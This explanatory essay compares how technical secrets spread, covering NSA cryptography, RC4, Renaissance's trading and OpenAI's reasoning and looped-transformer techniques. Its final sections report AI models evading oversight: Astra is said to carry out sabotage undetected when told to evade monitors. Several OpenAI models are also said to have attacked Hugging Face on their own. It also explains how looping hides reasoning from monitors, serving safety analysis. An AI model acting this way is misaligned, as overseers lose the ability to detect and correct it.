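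The rule got its main test in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The author had relied on public sources and interviews. A judge blocked the article in March, but in September a newspaper printed similar information. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine published the article. The legal dispute had delayed it by about six months and made it famous.

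Inman tried to get a similar law for cryptography. According to NSA's internal history, the bill was "dead on arrival" because Congress and the Carter administration both wanted to loosen the Pentagon's controls. The House committee found no legal basis for treating private ideas in cryptography as born classified.

### The arguments for and against restraint

Inman had two main worries about open research. Foreign governments might learn that their ciphers were weak and replace them, which would deprive NSA of intelligence. Academics might also publish principles that American cipher machines relied on, which would help foreign codebreakers. Following Kerckhoffs's principle would not remove this second danger, because a new attack can break a machine that everyone believed was sound, and governments replace such machines slowly. Wallerstein reports that some American machines still in use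 in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, and that NSA was designing others to last until 2030.

Outsiders could not easily judge these dangers because the evidence was secret. Inman told the House subcommittee that the congressional intelligence committee had seen documented cases in which publication caused the United States to lose vital information, but he could not describe them. He also said that the government had already examined every idea academics had published. He worried more about what the same people might find in the next ten years.

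Differential cryptanalysis would have been an excellent example for Inman, but he could not use it without giving away the secret. FEAL's weakness showed that capable designers abroad still did not know the attack in the 1980s. If IBM had explained its S-boxes in 1975, foreign governments could have tested and repaired their own ciphers.

The restrictions he proposed in 1979 were fairly modest. They would cover only a central core of critical information. The government would have to prove its case to a court and compensate anyone who lost money.

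Davida replied that nobody could separate the dangerous core from basic research. Much of the mathematics had other uses in computer science, and with microprocessors an abstract procedure could become a working cipher machine almost immediately. The historian David Kahn thought that policing ideas was impossible and would do the nation more harm than good. He had also pointed out that properly used ciphers were already unbreakable in practice, and that most military and diplomatic networks used such systems. If so, NSA had a limited amount to lose, though Inman said the agency would not still be in the business if it had no successes.

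Hellman made the strongest argument for publication when he told Stanford's lawyer that weak commercial cryptography was itself a threat to national security. The DES secret is evidence for his position as well as Inman's, because an American company designing its own cipher had no more warning of the differential attack than NTT did. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that a 1982 National Academy of Sciences review also concluded that "security through secrecy" would eventually weaken American technology enough to harm security.

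Inman eventually came to agree with much of Hellman's view. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the same decision again, he would ask how quickly the researchers could make their systems available to protect private and government information. As an example of the harm caused by weak protection, he cited the theft of part of the F-35 fighter's design. His original fears may still have been justified, because the public has never seen what intelligence NSA lost.

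### Research grants and voluntary review

NSA could also try to influence research by funding it. In August 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA, that it would not fund parts of his proposal. NSA wanted to pay for them instead. Adleman refused, fearing that the agency might classify his work. The Foundation gave him his grant in December, on condition that it could review any results that might need classifying before he published them. MIT objected to the same wording for Ronald Rivest, another co-inventor, and negotiated a different version. NSA had delayed the grants and attached conditions, but both men kept civilian funding.

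By then a group of academics, with NSA's general counsel as a member, was looking for a compromise. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because it had not been able to assess the need for secrecy. In 1981 it recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to NSA when they submitted them to a journal. If NSA objected and the author disagreed, a five-member committee could give advice, but the author remained free to publish. Only Davida voted against the plan, fearing that a voluntary system would lead to a compulsory one.

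By 1982 NSA had reviewed about 46 papers under the scheme and raised concerns about two, both of which it settled with the authors. The scheme therefore did little harm to research, but there is little sign that it kept anything important secret. NSA mainly feared that a "blockbuster" paper might get past review. The differential and linear attacks were results of this kind, and they came from researchers in Israel and Japan, where NSA had much less influence. The scheme lasted about ten years and, according to Inman, "fell apart" as the uses of cryptography multiplied.

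### Export controls and code as speech

Export controls on products were much more effective than any attempt to control papers. The US government treated encryption devices as munitions, even those that used DES, a cipher it had published itself. Companies needed a licence to sell strong encryption abroad. This slowed the spread of cryptography even within the United States, because companies were reluctant to make a strong version for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else.

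The rules also covered software, which raised the question of whether a program was a device or a publication. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program he had written. In 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. A panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled in May 1999 that the export rules unconstitutionally restrained that speech. The court withdrew the decision so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000 and the rehearing never took place.

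In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit appeals court also held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code. It sent the question of whether the export rules were unconstitutional back to the lower court and said that judges would have to weigh national security against free speech.

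## Two commercial secrets: the RC4 cipher and Renaissance Technologies' trading methods

The export rules also gave RSA Data Security, which sold the RSA system, a reason to keep its RC4 cipher secret. Ronald Rivest had designed RC4, a fast cipher, for the company in 1987. The company shipped it inside software, and in 1994 somebody posted the algorithm on the internet. The hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies has also traded with secret statistical methods since the 1980s, but it uses them only in-house. No working copy of them seems to have become public, though probably few of the methods it used in 1988 are still valuable.

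### How RC4 works

RC4 turns a key into a long stream of random-looking bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, and XORs each one with a byte of the message. The recipient uses the same key to produce the same stream, and a second XOR restores the message. Kaukonen and Thayer (1999), in *A Stream Cipher Encryption Algorithm "Arcfour"*, give the steps:

1. Fill a table with the numbers 0 to 255 in order.
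2. Go through the table and swap each entry with another. To find the other entry's position, keep a running total and add the current entry and the next byte of the key to it. All sums wrap round to 0 after 255.
3. To produce a byte, move pointer *i* on by one place, then move pointer *j* on by the number that *i* now points to. Swap those two entries and add them together. The sum gives the position of the byte to output.

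Suppose a toy version has only four entries, which the key has shuffled into 1, 3, 0, 2, and both pointers start at position 0. Pointer *i* moves to position 1, which holds 3, so *j* moves forward three places to position 3. Swapping the two entries gives 1, 2, 0, 3. The swapped numbers add up to 5, which wraps round to 1. Position 1 now holds 2, so the cipher outputs 2.

RC4 is about ten times faster than DES, according to Schneier's textbook chapter *Other Stream Ciphers and Real Random-Sequence Generators*. It is also short enough to memorize, as SecurityWeek remarks.

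### A secret inside a product

RSA Data Security kept RC4 as a trade secret instead of patenting it. Its president, Jim Bidzos, called this a "business decision", according to *RC4* (1994), a message signed "gnu". The company let people read the source code if they signed a nondisclosure agreement. It also sold RC4 as object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. RSA Data Security's *BSAFE 2.0 Announced* (1992) offers a toolkit containing the cipher for $450. Apple, Lotus and Microsoft built RC4 into their products, so many outsiders had a working copy, and anyone with enough patience could translate the object code back into readable steps.

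By 1992 the US government was giving faster export approval to software that used RC4. *RC4 article in Saturday (Sept 17) New York Times* (1994) reports that Bidzos suggested the company had agreed to keep the algorithm confidential as a condition of exporting it with short, 40-bit keys. That may have been a reason to continue the secrecy, but it can't explain why the company had chosen secrecy years earlier.

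### How outsiders confirmed the leak

On 9 September 1994 someone sent the RC4 source code to the Cypherpunks, a mailing list for opponents of the government's encryption controls. The sender used a remailer, which hides where a message came from. In the message, copied in *Alleged RC4 source code (message header only)* (1994), the sender claimed to have tested the code against RSA's toolkits.

Four days later Eric Rescorla, who had a legitimate copy of the toolkit, ran five test messages through both programs and got identical results. Sterndark's *RC4 Algorithm revealed* (1994) reposted the code with these results to a public newsgroup. In one test, both programs turned eight zero bytes into the same eight bytes of output. Two unrelated ciphers would agree on eight bytes by chance about once in 18 billion billion tries. Rescorla's longest test compared about 500 bytes.

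In the *Wall Street Journal* article *RSA Data Security Says Exposed Code Poses No Threat*, King (1994) assumed that whoever posted the code had broken a nondisclosure agreement. According to the "gnu" message, the person had more likely never signed one. The difference mattered because trade secret law gives no remedy against reverse engineering, although Erickson (1995), in *Putting the Genie Back in the Bottle*, noted that software licences often tried to forbid it.

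The company called in the FBI and the Customs Service and put out a warning about stolen trade secrets. A reply titled *RC4* (1994) pointed out that the warning never identified the posted code as RC4. A year later, outsiders who had studied the code reported that some keys were weak. In *RSA's comments on RC4 weak keys*, Baldwin (1995) posted the company's response, which treated the reports as findings about RC4 and so more or less acknowledged that the code was real.

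RC4 therefore stayed secret for about seven years, except from customers who had seen the code under contract. Official secrecy lasted about eight years if the 1995 statement counts as an acknowledgement. The company never formally published the algorithm.

### What RSA Data Security still owned

In *legal status of RC4?* (2000), Broiles reviewed what legal protection RC4 might still have. No known patent covered it, and it was no longer a trade secret because the algorithm was in a textbook. Copyright might still protect the code that someone had posted, but a programmer could avoid infringement by writing a new version from the published description. The company probably still had a trademark in the name, so other people called the cipher "Arcfour" or "ARC4", for "alleged RC4".

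McLellan, a consultant to the company, wrote in *legal status of RC4* (2000) that he had never heard of it suing anyone for using RC4 without a licence, although hundreds of commercial products used it without one. He reported that the company concluded from the episode that only patents could protect software. It obtained two on RC5, Rivest's next cipher. A patent on RC4 would have given the company ten more years of exclusive use than secrecy did.

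The business survived the leak. By 2000, about 700 manufacturers had licensed the toolkits, which were installed on half a billion machines. Customers were also paying for tested code from a known supplier, which a free algorithm did not replace.

The leak did not immediately make messages encrypted with RC4 easier to read, since the cipher was meant to follow Kerckhoffs's principle. Bidzos said that publication would show there was no trap door. But it also let outsiders look for weaknesses. Within a week Jenkins and Hal (1994) were discussing a slight statistical bias that Jenkins had found in RC4's output. In 2001 Scott Fluhrer, Itsik Mantin and Adi Shamir found a much more serious flaw in the first few bytes of output, which let attackers recover the keys of early Wi-Fi networks. Engineers had chosen RC4 for those networks in 1997, when anyone could already study it, so publication alone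 did not prevent bad uses of it.

Replacing a method that so many machines share is slow. According to Rivest and Schuldt's *Spritz* (2014), about half of the connections using TLS, the web's main encryption protocol, still relied on RC4 that year. The internet's standards body prohibited the use of RC4 in TLS in 2015. Microsoft's *Enforcement phase for Kerberos RC4 protections begins* (2026) announced the last stage of moving a Windows login system off RC4 in July 2026, nearly 32 years after the leak.

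### What outsiders know about Medallion

James Simons, a mathematician and former Cold War codebreaker, founded Renaissance in 1978. Its Medallion fund began trading in March 1988. Outsiders know much more about the fund's returns than about its methods, mostly because Gregory Zuckerman published the returns in a 2019 book. The finance professor Bradford Cornell analysed them in a paper that CXO Advisory summarises. From 1988 to 2018 the fund returned an average of 66.1% a year before fees and 39.2% after. It had no losing year before fees and, according to Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Unsolved Mystery of the Medallion Fund's Success*, only one after.

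Luck is a poor explanation for Medallion's 31 straight years of gains. If gains and losses were equally likely each year, the chance of such a run would be about one in two billion. Shares rise in most years, but The 7 Circles' *Renaissance*, citing Cornell's paper, reports that Medallion's returns tended to move slightly against the market.

Some popular figures are misleading. 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Greatest Fund Ever?* (2026) gives 66.1% as the compound growth rate, but that is the simple average. The compound rate was 63.3%, which would have turned $100 into $398.7 million, compared with about $678 million at 66.1%. Probably nobody earned either sum, because the fund seems to pay out large amounts each year to stay the same size, so investors could not have left all their profits in it.

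Few facts about the methods are documented. Renaissance trades by computer, using patterns that its staff find in data. Its lawyers have described some of its algorithms as useful for *statistical arbitrage* in shares, which generally means betting that prices will return to their usual relationship after drifting apart. Medallion "took off" after Robert Mercer and Peter Brown got the stock trading to work in 1995, according to the investment adviser PWL Capital (2020). Renaissance was not alone in trading on such patterns, since D. E. Shaw, which also uses mathematical models to exploit market anomalies, started in the same year as Medallion.

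Renaissance's success may come from many small advantages that add up, rather than one brilliant secret. If a trader makes equal, independent bets that each have a 51% chance of winning, the chance of being ahead is only a little better than even after 100 bets, but about 98% after 10,000. Finding many weak patterns and trading them cheaply could therefore be worth more than finding a single strong one.

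### How Renaissance keeps its methods

Renaissance runs its programs on its own systems, so outsiders see some effects of its trades but never receive the code. Its employees are also legally bound to secrecy. RSA Data Security could not have kept RC4 on its own systems, because both ends of a conversation needed the cipher.

They also have a strong financial reason to stay. Medallion is open only to employees and a few people connected to the firm. At the average return after fees, an employee with $1 million in the fund would make about $392,000 in a year. If leaving meant giving up the investment, a rival would have to offer that much on top of a salary.

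Some employees still left. Renaissance sued over two of them, alleging that they had used its secret algorithms to build an automated share-trading system for the hedge fund Millennium Partners. In 2007 Millennium paid Renaissance $20 million and fired the pair, and in 2008 Renaissance reached a confidential settlement with them. This account comes from *Renaissance Technologies Corp. Settles Trade Secrets Dispute* (2009), published by Renaissance's law firm, Cravath. Millennium evidently took the claim seriously, but a settlement doesn't establish what the two men took or whether it worked outside Renaissance.

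Lawsuits can also spread a secret. In 2024 the trading firm Jane Street accused two former traders of taking a strategy to Millennium, a claim they and Millennium denied. Jane Street kept the details out of its court filings, but a hearing in April accidentally revealed that the strategy involved options in India, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Jane Street Gets Millennium Trade Secrets Countersuit Dismissed* (2024). The judge refused to stop Millennium from using it. The parties settled that December, according to Claims Journal (2024). The Fashion Law's *The $1B Jane Street Clash Shows the High Stakes of Intangible Assets* (2025) says the case drew the attention of India's market regulator, which banned Jane Street from trading and ordered it to put $550 million in escrow.

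### Why the outcomes differed

| | RC4 | Medallion's methods |
|---|---|---|
| Working copies outside the firm | In every product that used RC4 | None known |
| People with access | Some staff, plus customers who signed an agreement | Some of about 310 staff (2021) |
| Size | One short algorithm | Probably a great many patterns, plus the systems to trade on them |
| Replacement | Difficult, because other people's products depend on it | Possible at any time without telling anyone |
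| Checking a stolen copy | Minutes, by comparing outputs | Possibly thousands of trades |

The most important difference is probably that outsiders had working copies of RC4, which they could take apart and use to check their results quickly. Someone who steals a trading pattern has no quick way to check it. With the 51% bets above, even 10,000 results would give only moderately strong evidence that the pattern was real.

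The number of insiders explains less. At the earlier example's leak rate of 0.002 per person per year, 310 people would keep a single secret for a median of about 13 months. But most of them probably know only part of the system, and a departing employee could easily memorize RC4 but not a large trading operation.

Finding new patterns may matter even more. Trading on a pattern tends to move prices in a way that weakens it, and rivals may find it too. Suppose a firm has 1,000 patterns, and half of them stop working every three years. It must find about 230 new ones in the first year to keep 1,000 working, and after ten years only about 100 of the originals still work. Stolen patterns would be valuable at first but would soon lose value. If the fund has lasted 38 years by continually making new discoveries, its age is no guide to how long each one stayed secret.

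The record fits this explanation fairly well. An analysis on a Harvard website, *Renaissance Technologies*, attributes success in this kind of trading to computing power, well-organised data and a large research team. Despite whatever went to Millennium, Medallion had no losing year before fees through 2018. Of Dollars And Data puts its returns for 1988 to 2021 at 62% a year before fees, and the fund has continued since Simons died in 2024. Rivals have long known that such returns were possible. A profile from about 2000, reproduced in TurtleTrader's *Jim Simons*, already reported returns of 35.6% a year, about twice those of the S&P 500 share index. If a single idea explained these returns, somebody else would probably have found it by now.

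In 2016, two larger Renaissance funds that are open to outsiders returned 21.5% and 10.7%, while Medallion made 25% after higher fees, according to Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020). If good data and engineers were enough, all the firm's funds might be expected to do about equally well. The gap may arise because only a limited amount of money can be invested in many small patterns before the trades move prices, which would also explain why Medallion stays the same size. Or Renaissance may reserve its best methods for Medallion, its employees' fund.

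Even if Renaissance constantly replaces the patterns it trades on, it could still have an old secret. It needs a way to tell new patterns from chance, and it could have had an unusually good one since the 1990s. Such a technique would be a method in the full sense, useful on new data every year, and it might stay exclusive to the firm for a very long time. Outsiders have no evidence that it exists, but the returns alone would look much the same with or without it.

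## Two techniques OpenAI withheld: reasoning training in 2024 and recurrent depth in 2026

Renaissance guards its methods closely, but AI companies used to publish theirs. In June 2017 researchers at Google published the equations, settings and training schedule for the *transformer*, the neural network design behind almost all of today's language models. OpenAI built its GPT models on this design, and in 2020 it still published the number of layers in GPT-3 and a breakdown of the training data. In its March 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, data and training method, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share so much.

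OpenAI has withheld the details of two techniques that let a model do more work before it answers. The first trains the model to reason in writing. OpenAI announced the results in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published a working method 130 days later. The second, *recurrent depth*, lets the model do more computation before it writes each word. A leak in September 2026 suggested that OpenAI was using it, but researchers had been publishing papers on the idea since 2018.

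### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It does better on hard problems if it first writes out intermediate steps, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, a model it had trained to reason in this way.

In the announcement, OpenAI said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Two graphs showed the model's mathematics scores rising steadily, one as OpenAI used more computing power for this training and the other as the model spent longer on each answer. On a 2024 qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, the full version of o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

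OpenAI did not say which problems it had trained the model on, how it had scored the answers or how much computing power it had used. It published a few complete chains of thought, but ordinary users saw only a summary. Its reasons for showing only a summary included competitive advantage and a wish to monitor the unedited reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It emailed some users who had tried to get the model to reveal its reasoning, threatening to cut off their access.

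The graphs were still very useful to rivals, because they showed that the approach worked and kept improving with more computing power.

### DeepSeek's recipe

Reinforcement learning requires a way to score each attempt. For essays, developers usually rely on people's ratings or on a second model that predicts those ratings, and the model being trained can learn to get higher ratings without writing better. Mathematics problems with known answers and programming tasks with tests largely avoid this difficulty, because a simple program can check the result.

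DeepSeek used such problems to train R1, which it released on 20 January 2025 with downloadable weights and a paper on how it had made the model. The paper begins with an experiment called R1-Zero. DeepSeek took its general model, V3-Base, and gave it no examples of good reasoning. The model wrote a group of answers to each question, and a program rewarded those that reached the correct result in the required format. DeepSeek then compared each answer's reward, *r<sub>i</sub>*, with the rest of the group:

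$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Suppose the model attempts a problem four times and succeeds once. If only correctness counts, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The successful attempt scores +1.73 and each failure scores −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the successful attempt slightly more likely and those in the failures slightly less likely. If the model succeeds more often when it works at length or checks its own steps, it will learn to do more of both without anyone showing it how to reason.

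During this training, R1-Zero's score on the same olympiad qualifying exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, and its answers grew much longer. But its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between languages. For R1, DeepSeek therefore started with a few thousand readable examples and added a reward for staying in one language. It used the resulting model to produce about 600,000 examples of successful reasoning and added 200,000 examples of other tasks. It then retrained V3-Base on the combined set and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

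R1 scored 79.8% on the exam, against 79.2% for the December 2024 version of o1. On a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 scored 75.7% and R1 scored 71.5%.

The paper also described failed attempts to score every step of the reasoning separately and to search through possible steps as a chess program searches through moves. Many outsiders had guessed that o1 worked in one of these ways, so knowing about the failures was useful to anyone trying to copy it. Users could also read R1's reasoning. According to *突发：OpenAI Astra模型被曝安全风险* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, R1 was the first mainstream reasoning model to give developers its complete chain of thought.

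### How long OpenAI was alone

From o1-preview to R1 there were 18 days left in September, 92 from October to December and 20 in January, which makes 130. Several other teams released related work in that time:

| Date | Days after o1-preview | Release | Training method published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | 69 | DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview | No |
| 22 November 2024 | 71 | Tülu 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI | Yes, but for shorter answers |
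| 28 November 2024 | 77 | Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview | No |
| 19 December 2024 | 98 | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No |
| 20 January 2025 | 130 | DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi k1.5 | Yes, both |

OpenAI had the method well before it had a product, so the 130 days between the two releases do not measure how long it had the method to itself. Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* that a project called "RLSlow" produced the first convincing results in mid-2023. DeepSeek had a working method by 20 November 2024, when it let the public try R1-Lite-Preview. OpenAI's exclusive period was therefore at most about 17 months, roughly four times the 130 days.

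Official secrecy lasted only about 14 months, if the September 2024 announcement counts as an acknowledgement. At GCHQ, official secrecy had continued long after the exclusive period ended. But OpenAI had a product to sell and wanted customers to know why it was better, so it acknowledged the method and kept the details secret.

### Why others caught up so soon

The best evidence for independent discovery came from OpenAI, which had little to gain from acknowledging it. In January 2025 Mark Chen, one of its senior research executives, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. In February 2024, seven months before o1-preview, DeepSeek had also published its method of comparing answers within a group.

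Other parts of the method had been published even earlier, including STaR, a 2022 technique from researchers at Stanford and Google in which a model writes out its reasoning and then trains on the attempts that reached the right answer. OpenAI's own publications were a less reliable guide to the method. In 2023 it published a paper and a large dataset on scoring each step of a model's reasoning separately, an approach that DeepSeek later tried and abandoned.

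Public hints probably affected the timing of rivals' work more than its content. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI had a project called Q\* that could solve some mathematics problems, and in July 2024 that it was working on reasoning under the name Strawberry. These reports and the graphs in the o1 announcement gave rivals good reason to put more people and computers on the problem, but did not explain how to solve it.

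The teams may also have succeeded at about the same time because that was when their general models became good enough. If every attempt at a problem fails, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds 15.6% of the time, as V3-Base did on the exam, has a 93% chance of solving a typical problem at least once in 16 attempts. For a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the chance is under 2%. A team that tried the same recipe on a much weaker model could reasonably have concluded that it didn't work.

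OpenAI also told the Financial Times that it had seen signs of *distillation*, meaning that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. That could have improved V3-Base, and DeepSeek later acknowledged that its web data contained some answers written by OpenAI's models, though it denied distilling them deliberately. But distillation is a poor explanation for the method, because OpenAI had hidden o1's reasoning and R1-Zero improved by practising on problems that a program could check. Within days of R1's release, a team at Berkeley used the same method to teach a small model to solve an arithmetic puzzle for under $30.

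The idea of rewarding successful reasoning was therefore already public in 2022. OpenAI's most valuable secret was probably the evidence that the idea would keep working at large scale, which the company revealed when it launched o1-preview. Its training recipe stayed private for longer, but at least two other companies soon had recipes that worked about as well.

### How recurrent depth works

A transformer passes information about each token through a stack of layers and then chooses the next token. Each layer has its own *weights*, the learned numbers that determine what it does. A model with recurrent depth, or *looped transformer*, passes the information through some of its layers more than once before choosing.

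The AI writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small model that runs its 22 layers twice. It does the work of a 44-layer model but has to store only 22 layers of weights. In other designs only the middle layers repeat:

$$\text{effective depth} = \text{layers before the loop} + (\text{looped layers} \times \text{loops}) + \text{layers after the loop}$$

A model that Jonas Geiping and colleagues published in 2025 has two layers before the loop, four inside it and two after it. When the loop runs 32 times, the model has an effective depth of 132 layers (2 + 4 × 32 + 2) but stores only eight.

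Looping saves memory but not computation, because the computer still has to do the work of every pass. It can make a small model perform like a larger one. 智东西 quotes a developer's estimate that a looped model with 7.25 trillion weights could match an ordinary one with 10 trillion. The estimate shows why a company might want the technique, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it applies to OpenAI's models.

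Looping can also reduce how much of a model's reasoning people can read. An ordinary model can do only a limited number of steps in a row before it must write a token, so it has to write down much of its working on a hard problem. Each extra loop lets a model do more steps without writing anything. Researchers call this unwritten reasoning "neuralese" (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

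### What was public before Astra

Recurrent depth is nearly as old as the transformer. The online primer *Recursive Transformers* traces it to Universal Transformers, published by Dehghani and colleagues in 2018. Another primer, *Looped Transformers*, lists a 2023 paper showing that a fixed set of looped layers can imitate a general-purpose computer, and a 2024 paper on how looping helps a model learn procedures that improve an answer step by step.

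By 2025 there was good evidence that looping helped with reasoning. In one Google paper, a model that ran a few layers several times came close to an ordinary model of the same effective depth on many reasoning tasks, according to 新智元's *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026). Geiping and colleagues found that their model, with 3.5 billion weights, improved as they added loops, up to about the amount of computation that a 50-billion-weight model would use. The 新智元 article overstates this result, reporting that the model performed as well as one with 50 billion weights.

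Companies were also releasing looped models. ByteDance's Ouro, from 2025, uses four loops. Nanbeige4.2-3B was trained on 28 trillion tokens of text, so it was much more than a laboratory experiment. Raschka had described its design about two months before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out. These models were still much smaller than the leading ones, and it was unclear whether looping was worth the extra computation at the largest scale.

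### Three days in September 2026

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported in *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that a new technique had improved the performance of OpenAI's Astra model but would make it reveal less of its thinking. An anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development told the publication that the technique was recurrent depth.

Pachocki replied on X the next day that the computation in OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was at most twice as deep as in GPT-4. He did not deny that Astra used loops. When Hashim's publication asked for more detail, OpenAI referred it to Pachocki's post.

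OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch admitted that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not mention recurrent depth.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Astra uses recurrent depth | An anonymous source; OpenAI did not deny it |
| Astra's computation is at most twice as deep as GPT-4's | OpenAI's chief scientist |
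| Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI |
| Recurrent depth made it harder to monitor | Nobody has established this, and an OpenAI researcher denied it |

Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, comes closest to reporting a confirmation that Astra uses looping. Kahn writes that Pachocki and several colleagues said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. If that was their wording, they admitted that Astra does loop. But Pachocki's own statement was only about depth, so it does not settle the question.

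A formula from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, shows why. It estimates the longest chain of calculations that a model can do without writing anything down. For an ordinary transformer this is roughly

$$\text{layers} \times \left(4\lceil\log_2 \text{width}\rceil + \lceil\log_2 \text{text length}\rceil + 17\right)$$

where the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a text of 131,072 tokens, the chain is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 5,160 steps. Running the 60 layers twice doubles this to 10,320, which is also the figure for an ordinary model with 120 layers. Anyone told only the depth could not tell the two designs apart.

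Pachocki's figure was also relative to GPT-4, whose architecture OpenAI had withheld in 2023, so outsiders could not convert it to a number of steps. It did rule out the most alarming possibility, a model that loops hundreds of times per token, provided that he was counting all the computation that can pass from one token to the next without going through the text. Some designs carry hidden results forward this way. Nine days after Astra's release, *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) proposed one in which the chain of hidden computation grows with every token.

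### What caused the drop in monitorability

OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could sometimes carry out sabotage without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned overall and found no sign that it hid coded messages in its written reasoning.

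Gizmodo reported that Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to greater intelligence and not to "architecture changes". Raschka largely agrees, arguing that stronger models make fewer mistakes and backtrack less, so they need less written working. He points out that GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol to reach similar performance, yet nobody concludes that Sol is harder to interpret. His argument appears in translation in 机器之心's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*.

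It explains shorter reasoning better than it explains Astra's ability to evade monitors. Redwood Research considers the cause unclear and thinks the public evidence is also consistent with greater depth contributing significantly. Only OpenAI could test this for Astra, by training two similar models, one with loops and one without, and it may already have done so.

### What OpenAI could still keep secret

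The idea of recurrent depth was public, as was the evidence that it worked in small models. OpenAI probably knew privately whether looping was worth the extra computation in a very large model, and how to train such a model reliably. The leak suggested that looping was worth it, since a company would be unlikely to build its flagship model with a technique that had failed in its own tests.

The leak did not reveal how much looping helped. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026) reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of logic puzzles and generalization, where Sol had scored 7.8%. OpenAI changed many things between the two models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from looping. Customers use Astra over the internet and never receive its weights, so they can't look for repeated layers either.

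No other leading developer seems to have announced a looped model in the three months after Astra's release. *OpenAI新模型陷入失控争议，首席科学家回应* (吕, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already discussing similar techniques. Either company could be using one without saying so, as OpenAI apparently did. It is therefore impossible to calculate how long OpenAI alone had the technique. The start of that period is also unknown, and if a rival tested the technique at the same scale first, OpenAI never had it exclusively.

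Public research has continued on much smaller models. In October 2026, *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Ma, 2026) reported more efficient ways to train and run looped models with up to 1.6 billion weights. One of them cut the memory needed for earlier text by two-thirds without lowering average test scores. A secret recipe would contain this sort of practical knowledge.

Despite its title, *Qwen 4 Is Looped!* (Titus, 2026) describes a private modification of an open-weight Alibaba model, not a looped model from Alibaba. In a controlled re-test, general accuracy was almost the same with loops (82.6%) as without (82.0%). On planning and bug-fixing tasks, the looped version reached the same accuracy with half as many tokens of written reasoning. An individual can therefore now experiment with the technique on an open-weight model, but this reveals little about how to train something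 like Astra.

### Why safety researchers wanted to know

Most of the earlier secrets mattered mainly to competitors or enemies, but safety researchers argued that Astra's architecture mattered to everyone, because companies read models' chains of thought to catch misbehavior. In July 2026 several OpenAI models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading the models' reasoning was one of the only ways investigators could work out what had happened.

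Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Several experts told Kahn they were less worried about Astra than about the precedent. They said other companies would probably copy OpenAI and go further, until nobody could follow how their models reasoned. Loops make it easier to go further, because a developer can add more of them without adding any weights. Geiping's model averaged 32 loops in training but could use 64 afterwards.

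OpenAI had also helped set the standard by which researchers judged it. In July 2025 about forty researchers, including Pachocki, had asked developers to test how well people could monitor their models and to publish the results. TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out that OpenAI has signed a European code of practice that requires it to report its evaluations to the EU's AI Office. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers to prefer architectures that need written reasoning, other things being equal.

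OpenAI published results showing that Astra was harder to monitor. But people who know only the results can't easily judge whether the next model will be even harder to monitor. A decline in monitorability caused by loops might continue as fast as a company chose to add them, while one caused by general intelligence would be harder to avoid.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after the release, aims to give outsiders this information without revealing the technique to rivals. Companies would report roughly how deep their models' hidden computation is, including for models used only internally, and independent evaluators would check the figures without needing to see the architecture. The evaluators could interview employees, who would also have a way to alert them to false figures. Redwood accepts that companies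 would have to share some intellectual property, but thinks the public interest justifies it.

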